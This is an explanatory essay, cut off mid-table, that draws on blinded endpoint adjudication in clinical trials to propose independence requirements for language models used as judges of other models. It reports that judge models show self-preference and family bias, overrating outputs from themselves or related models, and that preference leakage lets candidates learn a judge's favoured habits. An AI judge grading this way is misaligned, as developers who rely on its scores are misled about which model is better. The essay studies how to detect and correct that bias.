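# Independence requirements for AI evaluators, drawn from blinded endpoint adjudication in clinical trials

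## Why trials and AI developers need independent graders

In blinded endpoint adjudication, a group of experts decides whether a reported event, such as a stroke, counts towards a clinical trial's result. These experts did not treat the patients and do not know which treatment each patient received. AI developers have a similar grading problem. They increasingly use language models to grade the outputs of language models, and the grader is often the same model that produced the output, a close relative of it, or a model that helped to train it.

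The trial procedure excludes graders with a stake in the result, hides the treatment from those who grade, fixes the criteria in advance, often uses more than one reviewer, and leaves records that others can audit. Each safeguard addresses a particular kind of grader error, and some of these errors are more relevant to language models than others.

### Endpoints and the doctors who report them

In a randomised trial, patients are randomly assigned to receive either the treatment being tested or a comparison, which may be another drug, a placebo or usual care. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups' outcomes is evidence about the treatment. The endpoint is the outcome used to compare the treatments, such as a stroke or a death. The sponsor is the company or body that starts the trial and is responsible for it; in a drug trial, this is often the manufacturer.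 The site investigator is a clinician who treats trial patients at a participating hospital and is the first to report what happened to them.

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but it does not ensure that doctors later classify events the same way in both groups. Many endpoints require much more interpretation than death does. Suppose a patient arrives with a weak arm and recovers overnight, and the brain scan shows a faint mark that could be new or years old. The investigator has to decide whether this was a stroke, which the trial counts, or a passing episode, which it does not.

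Blinding means keeping an assessor from knowing which treatment a patient received. Some trials cannot blind the treating doctor. A surgeon, for example, knows who had the operation. In such an open trial, an investigator who expects the new treatment to prevent strokes may read a faint mark on a brain scan as old in a treated patient and as fresh in an untreated one. Even an honest investigator can do this when the case is doubtful. Expectations can also bias results against a new drug, when an investigator worried about its safety looks harder for harm among the patients who take it.

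Some endpoints leave more room for such judgements than others. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviews twelve studies that compared site investigators with central experts. In one large trial, the two groups agreed on about 90% of strokes. In another, they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event.

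### What regulators ask of an endpoint committee

An endpoint committee, also called a clinical events committee or an adjudication committee, is a group of experts who decide whether reported events meet the trial's definition of an endpoint. For each event, the committee works from a file that does not show which treatment the patient received.

The international standard for such committees comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has applied the current edition since July 2025. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) allows a sponsor to set up an endpoint committee "where appropriate" but does not require one. Committee members should typically not know the assigned treatments, "regardless of whether the trial itself is conducted in a blinded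 manner".

The guideline adds four conditions for any committee whose work could affect patients' safety or the reliability of the results. Members should have relevant expertise, and their conflicts of interest should be managed. The committee should have written operating procedures (its charter) and document its decisions. The condition on conflicts does not bar everyone with a tie to the sponsor, and the sponsor appoints the committee and remains ultimately responsible for the reliability of the data.

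The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar position. In its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), it expects endpoint committees to be blind to treatment in both open and blinded trials. The draft has no effect until FDA finalises it, and FDA still lists its March 2006 guidance as the final version. The 2006 guidance differs little on blinding and is more explicit about when endpoint committees are useful. In it, FDA called them particularly valuable when endpoints are subjective or need a complex definition, and when doctors or patients know the treatment. Both documents give sponsors nonbinding recommendations.

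Both FDA documents are mainly about a different body, the data monitoring committee. This committee reviews the accumulating results while the trial runs and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. It has to compare the treatment groups to weigh benefit against harm, so it usually works with unblinded data. FDA therefore advises in the draft that the committee should not adjudicate endpoints. A member who knew that the new drug was two strokes short of a convincing advantage would find it hard to ignore that when judging an ambiguous scan. The separation also helps the monitoring committee, because the data it reviews are more accurate if blinded experts have already classified the events.

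### Language models as judges

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model that grades the output of the model under evaluation, called the candidate. Developers use judges because many tasks, such as writing a summary or advising a customer, have no answer key that a program could check responses against, and human graders are slow and expensive. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, developers use judges to rank models, to support decisions during development and to select preference data, the examples of better and worse answers from which a model learns. A model trained on this data can therefore learn the judge's errors.

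Judges work in three common formats. In a pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question, and these choices produce a win rate. With a numeric score, the judge gives a single answer a mark. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to give its reasoning and then a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A rubric breaks the standard into written criteria that an output passes or fails one by one. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the judge answers Yes or No to each check, and by default an output passes only if every answer is Yes. Developers can also give the judge a reference answer in any of these formats.

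Pairwise comparison can rank answers more accurately than rubric scoring, even though a rubric is the grading format closest to the work of an endpoint committee, which also applies a written definition to one case at a time. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers graded model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers deliberately produced at three quality levels. Their pairwise choices recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The same pattern held when language models did the grading.

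In any format, the raw score reflects both the candidate's quality and the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. That judge would give a candidate that got everything wrong a score of 30%, and one that got everything right a score of 90%.

### How a judge and a candidate can be related

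A site investigator is visibly tied to a trial by treating the patients and knowing what they received. The ties between two language models are less visible because they lie in how developers built them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of relatedness between models.

An AI judge can be related to the model it grades in three ways. The closest is identity, where the two are the same model. A judge that grades its own outputs may rate them higher than their quality warrants, which is called self-preference. The next closest is inheritance, where one model is a fine-tuned version of the other (a copy with further training) or learned from text the other wrote. The judge can be either the original model or the one derived from it. The loosest is membership of the same model family, meaning models from one developer's line that share architecture,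 training data or training methods, such as different sizes or versions of GPT. A judge that overrates other members of its family shows family bias.

Li and colleagues drew these distinctions for a slightly different pair, the judge and the model that generated the candidate's training data. If those two are related, the candidate may have learned habits of style, format and wording that the judge scores highly, even if the judge and candidate have different names and come from different companies. This problem, called preference leakage, is hard to detect from outside because most developers do not disclose their training data. The conditions for it are common. Li and colleagues found that researchers used the most advanced models, such as GPT-4, both to write training data and to grade the results, including on two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

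One model family can also fill several roles in a single evaluation. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Anthropic's Claude models served as judge and also wrote and revised the rubrics. This arrangement is common and convenient, but in a trial it would resemble recruiting the adjudication committee and the people who write its charter from one department.

### Differential error and equal error

Every grader makes mistakes, but a comparison can still be valid despite many of them. The damage depends on whether the error rate is the same for each thing being compared. When the rates differ, the mistakes are called differential error, and they can favour one side.

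In a hypothetical comparison, two candidate models each fail 20% of their tasks, and the judge is related to one of them. The judge never fails a good output, but it overlooks 10% of the unrelated model's failures and 30% of the related model's. In a second comparison, between two other candidates, the judge is unrelated to either and overlooks 20% of each model's failures.

| Case | Candidate | True failure rate | Failures missed | Reported failure rate |
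|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential error | Unrelated model | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Differential error | Judge's relative | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| Equal error | Model A | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Equal error | Model B | 20% | 20% | 16% |

In the first case, the judge reports a gap of four percentage points between two equally good models. The model related to the judge could even be worse and still appear better. If it failed 25% of its tasks, the judge would report 17.5%, below the other model's 18%. In the second case, the judge reports a gap of eight points instead of the true ten, but still correctly ranks model B as better.

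This problem doesn't show up in the judge's overall accuracy. With 1,000 tasks per model, the first judge misses 20 failures of one model and 60 of the other, so 80 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong and its accuracy is 96%. The second judge misses 60 and 40, so 100 verdicts are wrong and its accuracy is 95%. Although the first judge is more accurate, it reports a difference between its models that doesn't exist, while the second ranks its models correctly.

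A larger test does not remove the false gap either, and it makes the gap look more certain. At 1,000 tasks per candidate, the usual 95% confidence interval around the gap runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points and already excludes zero. At 10,000 tasks, it narrows to between 3 and 5 points.

The arithmetic generalises. Let *p* be a candidate's true failure rate, *m* the share of its failures that the judge misses, and *f* the share of its good outputs that the judge wrongly fails. The reported failure rate *r* is then

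*r* = (1 − *m*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If *m* and *f* are the same for both candidates, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (1 − *m* − *f*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

When *m* and *f* are the same for both candidates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a fixed factor. As long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, which is true of any judge better than guesswork, the gap shrinks but keeps its direction, and two equally good candidates come out equal. If *m* or *f* differs between the candidates, these results are no longer guaranteed, and a gap can appear even when *p*₁ and *p*₂ are identical.

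Epidemiologists have long known this result as differential misclassification, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) applies it to automatic graders. The experiment compared ways of pressuring a model and did not examine whether the judge and candidate were related. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic grader that combined fixed rules with a judge marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Over a balanced sample of 288 answers, the grader achieved a good F1 score of 0.92 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Yet its false alarm rate ranged from 3% under one prompt to 33% under another, although with so few answers per prompt those differences could be chance.

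A second, matched sample gave firmer evidence. According to the automatic grader's verdicts, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral request to reconsider. According to the reference labels, which the test treated as correct, the increase was 2.3 points and could have been zero. Another language model produced those labels, so the seven-point gap measures disagreement between two models rather than error against the truth. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the six models under test, regraded the 288 answers and largely agreed with the reference labels. Crayton counted this as corroboration but not as independent validation.

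In simulations based on real stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues found that misclassifying about 2% to 6% of participants in a way that favoured one treatment was enough to change the result. It took far more random error to do the same. In one example, a trial of 5,000 patients of whom a fifth had an event, 65% of events (about 13% of participants) had to be misclassified. The simulations show what bias could do, but none of the stroke trials in the review would have reached a different conclusion without central adjudication.

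A judge unrelated to either candidate can also distort a comparison between them, because kinship is only one source of differential error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology exam questions. Each judge was scored with Youden's index, which is 0 for a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge; it equals the factor 1 − *m* − *f* above. A judge from the Gemma family scored 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, showed the same pattern, with 0.09 and 0.38. Something about Gemma's answers made them harder for both judges to grade, so the Gemma judge's lower score on them is not enough to show family bias. Testing for that bias requires an unrelated judge's verdicts on the same answers.

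### Matching the roles

| In a trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Treatments under comparison | Candidates |
| Reported event | One output on one task |
| Endpoint definition | Pass criterion for the task |
| Sponsor | Developer that builds a candidate and commissions the evaluation |
| Site investigator who knows the treatment | Judge related to a candidate |
| Endpoint committee | Unrelated judge, or a panel of several judges |
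| Charter | Rubric and written grading instructions |
| Blinding to treatment | Hiding which model wrote the output |

The analogy between clinical trials and AI evaluation is loose in several places. In a trial, a site investigator reports on a patient, and trial staff can remove references to the treatment from the file because they are usually separate from the clinical facts. In AI evaluation, the candidate model writes the text that the judge reads, so deleting the model's name leaves its phrasing and layout, which may be what the judge responds to. AI development also has no settled counterpart to the data monitoring committee. The closest is the team that watches scores during development and decides whether to continue, and in many companies nothing prevents that team from also choosing the judge.

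The largest difference between clinical trials and AI evaluation is what counts as a stake in the outcome. For members of trial monitoring committees, FDA lists financial conflicts of interest and intellectual ones, such as being known to hold strong views on the merits of the treatments. A language model has no salary, shares or career. Its "interest" is a statistical tendency to favor models from its own family, which may come partly from familiarity with the way they write. *Who Judges Matters* reports that judge models assigned answers from their own family about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word), on average, that they assigned answers from other families. Controlling for this familiarity removed 61% of the measured family effect but left a significant remainder.

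Disclosure rules and the threat of lost reputation work on people because people can anticipate consequences and restrain themselves. With an AI judge, the developer instead has to measure the bias and then remove it, correct for it or choose another judge. The developer has an ordinary financial interest in the result, which affects the evaluation through each of those choices.

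## How an endpoint committee reaches a verdict

A trial's sponsor usually appoints the endpoint committee and pays for its work, so the committee's procedure has to prevent the sponsor's interest in the result from influencing the verdict on each patient. Following one suspected heart attack from the hospital to the trial database is the easiest way to see how.

Gallagher, Dumbleton and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, describe an open-label trial planned to enrol 25,210 people in Britain with kidney disease, who will either take 75 mg of aspirin a day or continue their usual care. There is no placebo, so patients and doctors know who takes aspirin. The main endpoint combines heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, which a blinded committee adjudicates.

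Suppose a 68-year-old man in the aspirin group of such a trial goes to hospital with chest pain. Two blood tests, three hours apart, measure his troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. His levels are 50 and then 65 nanograms per litre, both above the limit for healthy people. The hospital doctor diagnoses unstable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, without a heart attack) and sends him home two days later. The trial counts heart attacks but not angina, so his event counts only if the committee classifies it as a heart attack.

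### What the charter settles in advance

The most detailed recommendations for endpoint committees in heart trials came from a 2013 meeting held by FDA and the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium, a partnership of academics, companies and regulators. They held it because there was no definitive regulatory policy on how to run such committees. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) presents the recommendations, which are not regulatory guidance. Seltzer was an employee and shareholder of ACI Clinical, which specialises in endpoint committees, but he and his co-authors advised against using a committee for the main cardiovascular endpoints in blinded trials run by cardiologists. They recommended external committees for open-label trials.

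Most of the charter provisions below come from their paper. The last comes from a list that Bram Zuckerman of the FDA gave at a 2021 Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) workshop, summarised in DCRI's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2024).

| Charter provision | What it settles | In the chest pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint definitions | Which findings make an event count | How far troponin must rise, and with what symptoms |
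| Case selection | Which events the committee reviews | Only reported heart attacks, or every hospital stay for chest pain |
| File contents | What reviewers receive, and which gaps make a case impossible to assess | Discharge summary, heart tracings, troponin results with times |
| Voting rules | Which questions reviewers answer | Heart attack or not, and perhaps which type |
| Decision rules | Majority or unanimity, separate votes or discussion | What happens if one reviewer says yes and the other no |
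| Expertise | What members must know | Experience of diagnosing heart attacks |
| Quality control | How staff check the committee's work | Whether the case may come back for a second, blind review |

Trials differ in who writes these rules. *Study design and rationale of the 'Balloon-Expandable Cobalt Chromium SCUBA Stent* (Choi, Rha and colleagues, 2016) gave the task to the committee in a Korean trial comparing two stents for the pelvic arteries. At the start of the trial, the committee's members, cardiologists with no part in the study, were to set the minimum data required and the steps for classifying an event.

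Sponsors often have a say as well. Seltzer and colleagues accept that a sponsor may influence which events the committee reviews, how the charter defines them and how the process runs. But once the charter is signed and review has begun, they want the reviewing doctors and the organisation that runs the committee to be completely independent of the sponsor. The sponsor can still argue for a definition that suits its drug before the first case is reviewed, and blinding the reviewers later does not correct for that.

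### Who may not sit on the committee

Seltzer and colleagues recommend at least three members, preferably with several years' experience of the disease. They would exclude anyone with an "unmanageable" financial or intellectual conflict of interest. Their examples are a seat on a board, significant shareholdings, participation in the trial or intimate knowledge of it, and the hope of personal gain from publishing the committee's work. Members should hold no other significant role, such as a place on the data monitoring committee, and should not represent the sponsor before regulators except to explain how the endpoint committee works.

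A later consensus statement among research organisations, *Independence of clinical events committees* (Spitzer, Fanaroff and colleagues, 2022), set a stricter standard. It defines an independent adjudicator as someone with no other role in the trial. The adjudicator should have no conflict of interest with the sponsor, the manufacturer, the steering committee, the coordinating centre, the participating hospitals, the statistician or the regulator, among others. Conflicts can include unpaid advisory posts, close family ties, and ties that only look as if they might influence a member.

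Trial protocols tend to describe their endpoint committees more briefly. *Impact of renin-angiotensin system inhibitors continuation versus discontinuation on outcome* (Legrand, Futier and colleagues, 2019) is the protocol for an open-label trial in France to test whether patients should stop taking certain blood pressure drugs before major surgery. The committee was to consist of cardiologists, neurologists, kidney specialists and anaesthetists who were not investigators in the trial.

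Some charters are less strict about independence. Applied Clinical Trials' *Endpoint Adjudication of Events Charter Template* (2016), written by an online group of practitioners, lets an adjudicator also take part in the study. The sponsor must then make sure that this person does not judge events they reported or accidentally learn which treatments patients received. Any verdict on a case in which the adjudicator was involved is void.

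Under all of these rules, the sponsor still pays for the committee. According to an article in Journal for Clinical Studies, the sponsor can run the committee in-house, hire a contract research organisation or hire a specialist firm. Even when a regulator doubts the first committee's work, the sponsor may hire the second. In *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022) report that Merck, which sponsored this trial of its diabetes drug, engaged a new academic group to review events again after feedback from the FDA.

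Independence here means managing conflicts of interest and keeping roles separate. The sponsor pays the reviewers but does not take part in their decisions, and the reviewers do not know which verdict would help the sponsor. If they can work out which treatment a patient received, much of this protection is lost.

### Finding the event

The site investigator may have no heart attack to report, because the hospital doctor diagnosed angina. A committee that reviews only reported heart attacks would then never see the patient's file.

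Trials can look for such cases in other ways. Gallagher and colleagues plan to follow their patients through routinely collected health data and yearly questionnaires. *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes* reports that staff in nine studies of the diabetes drug searched the trial databases for adverse-event terms that might point to an unreported event. Monitors and adjudicators could also flag events they came across. Seltzer and colleagues suggest adding searches for certain medicines and laboratory results.

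A systematic search can find many heart attacks that sites did not report. *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial* (Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues, 2001) describes the search in PURSUIT, a trial of the anti-clotting drug eptifibatide in 10,948 patients. A computer program flagged 5,005 patients by looking for heart attacks reported by sites, raised heart enzymes, suspicious heart tracings, further episodes of poor blood supply to the heart and urgent procedures to reopen arteries. The committee confirmed a heart attack in 1,415 of these patients, but sites had reported only 599 of the 1,415. The committee also rejected 167 heart attacks that sites had reported.

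PURSUIT was placebo-controlled, so the sites' omissions do not imply that doctors were favouring a treatment they could see. Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues reviewed the conflicting cases in *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments* (2001). Of the 816 heart attacks that only the committee had identified, 271 were enzyme rises without symptoms or changes on the heart tracing, and 202 followed bypass surgery. The team concluded that many doctors were reluctant to diagnose a heart attack in patients they were treating, especially when the enzyme rise was small. But the missed events were not all trivial, since 7.2% of these 816 patients died within 30 days, compared with 1.7% of patients in whom neither the committee nor the sites found a heart attack.

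Adjudicators can find additional heart attacks by reviewing reports of angina. In ASCEND, a trial of aspirin and omega-3 fatty acids in people with diabetes, they reviewed 968 reports of hospital stays for angina and found 86 non-fatal heart attacks, according to *Comparison of the Accuracy and Completeness of Records of Serious Vascular Events*. They also confirmed 363 of the 494 heart attacks that participants had reported. The angina reports therefore accounted for almost a fifth of the heart attacks from these two sources, and adjudicators reviewed about eleven of these reports for each heart attack they found.

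To save work, Seltzer and colleagues suggest sorting cases by how doubtful they are. If a site reports a heart attack and the database holds both the symptoms and the blood results to support it, a program could confirm it automatically. If the database holds only part of that evidence, the case would go to the committee. If the database holds evidence of a heart attack that the site did not report, the committee might review the first 50 such cases and then, depending on what it finds, only a tenth of the rest. The man with chest pain would fall into this last group, and the committee might never see his file. Seltzer and colleagues present the scheme as a subject for research.

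A search cannot recover evidence that nobody collected. In an open-label trial, a doctor who knows that a patient is not taking aspirin may worry more about the patient's chest pain and order more troponin tests. More testing finds more small heart attacks, so the group without aspirin could appear to have more of them even if the true numbers were equal. Even if a blinded committee classified every file correctly, its results would still include this bias.

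### Preparing the file

Once staff have identified the case, they assemble the evidence. In PURSUIT, each folder held the trial's data forms, discharge summaries, enzyme results, heart tracings and a worksheet that summarised events, procedures and enzyme results, with translations where necessary. Seltzer and colleagues advise doing this while the trial is running, because a site may be unable to find a missing record years later.

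Missing records weaken a trial even if nobody has tampered with the files. Some committees can request more material before deciding, as reviewers could in a Danish diabetes study, *Validity of Danish register diagnoses of myocardial infarction and stroke against experts*. Others need a default rule for incomplete records. *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* describes a later review of blocked arteries among patients taking a leukaemia drug. If an entry recorded only a mild symptom, with no hospital stay or change in medication, the committee counted it as no event unless the entry also named an anatomical diagnosis. Such a rule treats all incomplete records alike, but it can still distort a comparison if one group's records are less complete than the other's.

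In an open-label trial, someone also has to remove whatever would reveal the treatment. In *Short or Long Antibiotic Regimes in Orthopaedics (SOLARIO)*, a protocol for a trial of antibiotics in bone and joint infections, staff redact any mention of the antibiotics, their side effects, the monitoring they require and how patients received them, including any catheter in a vein. A reviewer who read about a long-term catheter could guess that the patient was on a long course.

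For the man with chest pain, staff would have to delete aspirin from his list of medicines, along with any remark about his group. Side effects are harder to handle. Gallagher and colleagues expect aspirin to cause more major bleeding, so a note of a stomach bleed the week before would strongly suggest that he was taking it. But heavy bleeding can also deprive the heart muscle of oxygen, so deleting the note to protect the blinding would remove information relevant to why his troponin rose.

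In some trials, the diagnostic tests can reveal which group a patient is in. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* (Pedersen, Stengaard and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of ruling out a heart attack. One used repeated troponin tests, and the other combined a single troponin test with a test for copeptin, a marker that rises earlier. Staff wrote a plan in each patient's record based on the tests the patient was due to have, so anyone who read the plan could tell the patient's group. Even without the plan, the number of troponin results would be a clue.

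The site investigator's opinion is another possible leak, and trials do not always remove it. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes the files in POINT, a double-blind trial of clopidogrel after minor strokes. Sites uploaded redacted discharge summaries, consultation notes, scan reports and laboratory values, with a short narrative by the investigator. Adjudicators then confirmed or rejected the investigator's diagnosis. Showing them the investigator's opinion carries less risk in a double-blind trial, because the investigator does not know the treatment either. In an open-label trial, the same narrative could convey the investigator's expectations to the blinded adjudicators even with every drug name blacked out. Leaving out the narrative would close that route, though the discharge summary would still contain the hospital doctor's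 diagnosis.

Redaction relies on someone spotting every clue. A trial of antibiotics for newborn babies with sepsis, described in *Comparison of efficacy of a 7-day versus a 14-day course*, avoids some of that work by recording outcome data on a detachable part of the form. This part carries a serial number but not the baby's identity or treatment group, and the adjudicator receives only this part.

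The consortium's recommendations are inconsistent on whether open-label trials need blinded adjudication. In one passage, Seltzer and colleagues exempt open-label studies from blinding where it is not possible. In the next, they say that the committee should be blinded in open-label trials and that staff should remove identifying information from the files. Practice has also been inconsistent. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* covers 125 open trials whose main outcome required an assessor. Only 33 reported blinded assessment, 28 reported unblinded assessment, and 64 reported neither.

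### Two separate readings

The file now goes to two reviewers. In the Danish study, the organisers chose two of the four committee members at random for each case. POINT's software also picked two reviewers at random, from specialists in the relevant type of event. Each reviewer works alone. Seltzer and colleagues prefer this to a meeting because one dominant personality can sway a group.

The reviewers apply the charter's definition, which may differ from the hospital doctor's. In a trial of intravenous iron for dialysis patients, described in *High-dose intravenous iron reduces myocardial infarction in patients on haemodialysis*, the committee required a rise or fall in a heart marker, preferably troponin, with at least one value above a set limit. A steady high value did not qualify. The Danish manual also required a clinical setting consistent with poor blood supply to the heart.

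Definitions can be much more elaborate. In PURSUIT, the enzyme threshold depended on the patient's recent history. For a first heart attack, any value above the normal limit could be enough, provided the heart-specific enzyme made up at least 3% of the total. The value had to be at least three times the normal limit within 24 hours of a procedure to open an artery, and at least five times within 36 hours of bypass surgery, because these procedures can themselves raise the enzyme. If both enzyme results and heart tracings were missing, reviewers went by the balance of the clinical evidence.

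Even with a written definition, some cases remain doubtful. The man's troponin rose from 50 to 65, or 30%. In *Independent Predictors of Repeat Emergency Room Presentations*, a study of emergency patients with chest pain, reviewers had guidance that a change of 50% confirmed a heart attack and a change of 20% to 50% suggested one, particularly if the symptoms were convincing. Under that guidance, one careful reviewer could classify his case as a heart attack and another as angina.

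The two clinicians in that study agreed on 85% of cases. Raw agreement flatters reviewers, though, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Theirs was 0.58, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64% of cases.

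A yes-or-no verdict does not show this kind of doubt. Mahaffey and colleagues reviewed 540 heart attacks in PURSUIT that only the committee had identified, excluding those related to heart procedures. They judged that clinicians would disagree about 98 of them. The share open to disagreement was 2% in North America and 42% in Latin America, although the Latin American figure comes from only 36 patients. Participants in the Duke workshop discussed having reviewers state how confident they were that an event had occurred.

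### Settling a disagreement

Suppose that one reviewer classifies the man's case as a heart attack and the other does not. The next step depends on the charter.

| Trial or study | First step after a disagreement | If it remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| PURSUIT | A committee of cardiologists decides by consensus | No further step described |
| POINT | A third reviewer judges the case alone | The chair decides |
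| TECOS, second review | The same two reviewers meet | The chair decides |
| PACE, suspected blocked heart artery | A third cardiologist reviews the case | A panel meets |
| Danish diabetes study | All four members assess the file | They meet and reach a consensus |

A third vote does not always produce a majority. One reviewer may find a heart attack, another may find none, and the third may decide that the file contains too little information to tell. Seltzer and colleagues would have the members meet to discuss such a case.

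A meeting lets reviewers point out evidence that a colleague missed, but it also brings back the social pressure that separate voting was meant to prevent. If the first two reviewers meet, a junior doctor may defer to a senior one. PURSUIT limited one source of influence by withholding the first two verdicts from the cardiologists who settled the case. The trial also sent a case through review again if anyone obtained additional records, so that decisions were based on similar documents.

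### Recording the verdict and checking consistency

If the cardiologists find that the man had a heart attack, the trial database counts him as having had an endpoint event, but his medical record keeps the hospital's diagnosis of angina. Applied Clinical Trials' template calls for a record of each reviewer's assessment as well as the final one, so that an auditor can see how the committee reached its decision. If a site sends new information after the committee has decided a case, reviewers judge the case again and the new verdict replaces the old one. A site can also have the whole file reopened if it disputes a verdict with objective evidence.

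In the process described so far, a case gets further review only when its two reviewers disagree, so if both make the same mistake, the case closes. Mahaffey and colleagues guarded against this in PURSUIT by sending 10% of the agreed cases to the full committee, which reviewed them blind and found no systematic inconsistencies. POINT had no such check. Farrant and colleagues list as a limitation of the trial that nobody resubmitted decided cases to see whether individual adjudicators were consistent over time.

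Reviewers who judge the same case twice can be quite inconsistent. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had reviewers re-examine the records of 50 patients who had died and decide again whether care had caused harm. The kappa between a reviewer's first and second answers was only 0.61. Harm from care is a looser concept than a heart attack, so a trial committee with a strict definition may be more consistent. At the Duke workshop, Lynn Perkins of Duke University recommended that trials set targets for disagreement between adjudicators, and between the committee and the sites, and monitor both.

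A committee can be consistent with itself and still differ from another committee. In the second review of TECOS, Scirica and colleagues compared the verdicts of two experienced academic groups on 998 possible hospital admissions for heart failure. The groups used the same definition and agreed on 825 cases, or 82.7% (a kappa of about 0.60). The new committee rejected 102 events that the first had accepted and accepted 71 that the first had rejected. Some of the difference came from additional records and from the first group's partial use of an algorithm. Committees also develop their own conventions for hard cases, and Scirica and colleagues note that when two committees differ, there is no method for telling which verdict is correct.

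Conventions can also drift within a single committee as members leave or grow used to certain cases. If the committee became more willing to call small troponin rises heart attacks halfway through the aspirin trial, it would count more heart attacks overall. Random assignment spreads patients from both groups across the whole period, so blinded reviewers would apply the looser standard to both. The change would favour one group over the other only if one group had more borderline cases, or if the files revealed which treatment patients had received.

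## What blinding and central review change in trial results

An endpoint committee needs specialists, redacted files and a procedure for disagreements, whereas the trial already collects the site investigators' diagnoses. Findings on whether a committee changes the result seem to conflict. In 21 trials where blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, the unblinded assessors made treatments look considerably better. In 47 trials where a committee and the sites both assessed the endpoint, the average result was the same with either set of assessments.

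### The ratio of odds ratios

Most of these comparisons use the ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group. When the event is a bad outcome, an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

Suppose 100 patients in a trial get a new wound dressing and another 100 get the standard one, and the endpoint is a wound that has not healed after 12 weeks. A blinded nurse examines all 200 patients, and so does a surgeon who knows which dressing each patient had. They disagree about only six patients, all of whom had the new dressing. The surgeon considers these six wounds healed, and the nurse considers them unhealed.

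| Assessor | Unhealed, new dressing | Unhealed, standard dressing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded nurse | 20 of 100 | 25 of 100 | (20/80) / (25/75) = 0.75 |
| Unblinded surgeon | 14 of 100 | 25 of 100 | (14/86) / (25/75) = 0.49 |

The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one, here 0.49 / 0.75 = 0.65. A ratio of 1 means both assessors find the same treatment effect. A ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessor's verdicts are more favourable to the new treatment than the blinded assessor's.

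Researchers would describe a ratio of 0.65 as an exaggeration of 35%, which is easy to misread. The surgeon's odds ratio is 35% lower than the nurse's, but the apparent benefit has doubled. Although the two assessors agree on 97% of patients, the new dressing cuts the odds of an unhealed wound by 25% according to the nurse's verdicts and by 51% according to the surgeon's.

### Two assessors for the same patients

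*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes required considerable judgement, such as whether a fracture had healed. In one trial of laser treatment for angina, the unblinded grade came from a cardiologist who interviewed the patient, while the blinded grade was based on an interview by an assistant.

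The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Unblinded assessors favoured the experimental treatment more than blinded assessors did in 15 of the 21 trials. Individual ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so the average is a poor guide to any single trial, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using it to correct an individual trial's result. In a trial that compared a pill for an eye infection with an older, intravenous form of the same drug, the unblinded assessors probably favoured the intravenous form. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues reversed the direction of that trial in their analysis, the pooled ratio fell to 0.57.

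The unblinded assessors recorded fewer treatment failures than the blinded ones in both groups. The bias arose because this shortfall was larger among patients who had received the experimental treatment.

| Group | Failures, blinded | Failures, unblinded | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% |
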